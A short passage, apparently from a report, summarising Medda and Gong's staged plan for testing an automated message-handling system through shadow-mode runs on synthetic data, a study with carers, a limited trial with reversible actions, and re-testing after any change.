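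Medda and Gong propose that, after scripted tests, the system should process synthetic or anonymised messages for a period without acting on them. This could reveal problems the scripted tests didn't cover, though it can't show how people will respond to the alerts. The next steps would be a study with carers and professionals, then a small trial limited to recommendations and a few reversible actions. After any change to the model, the rules or the connected tools, their design also suspends automation until the system passes its tests again.
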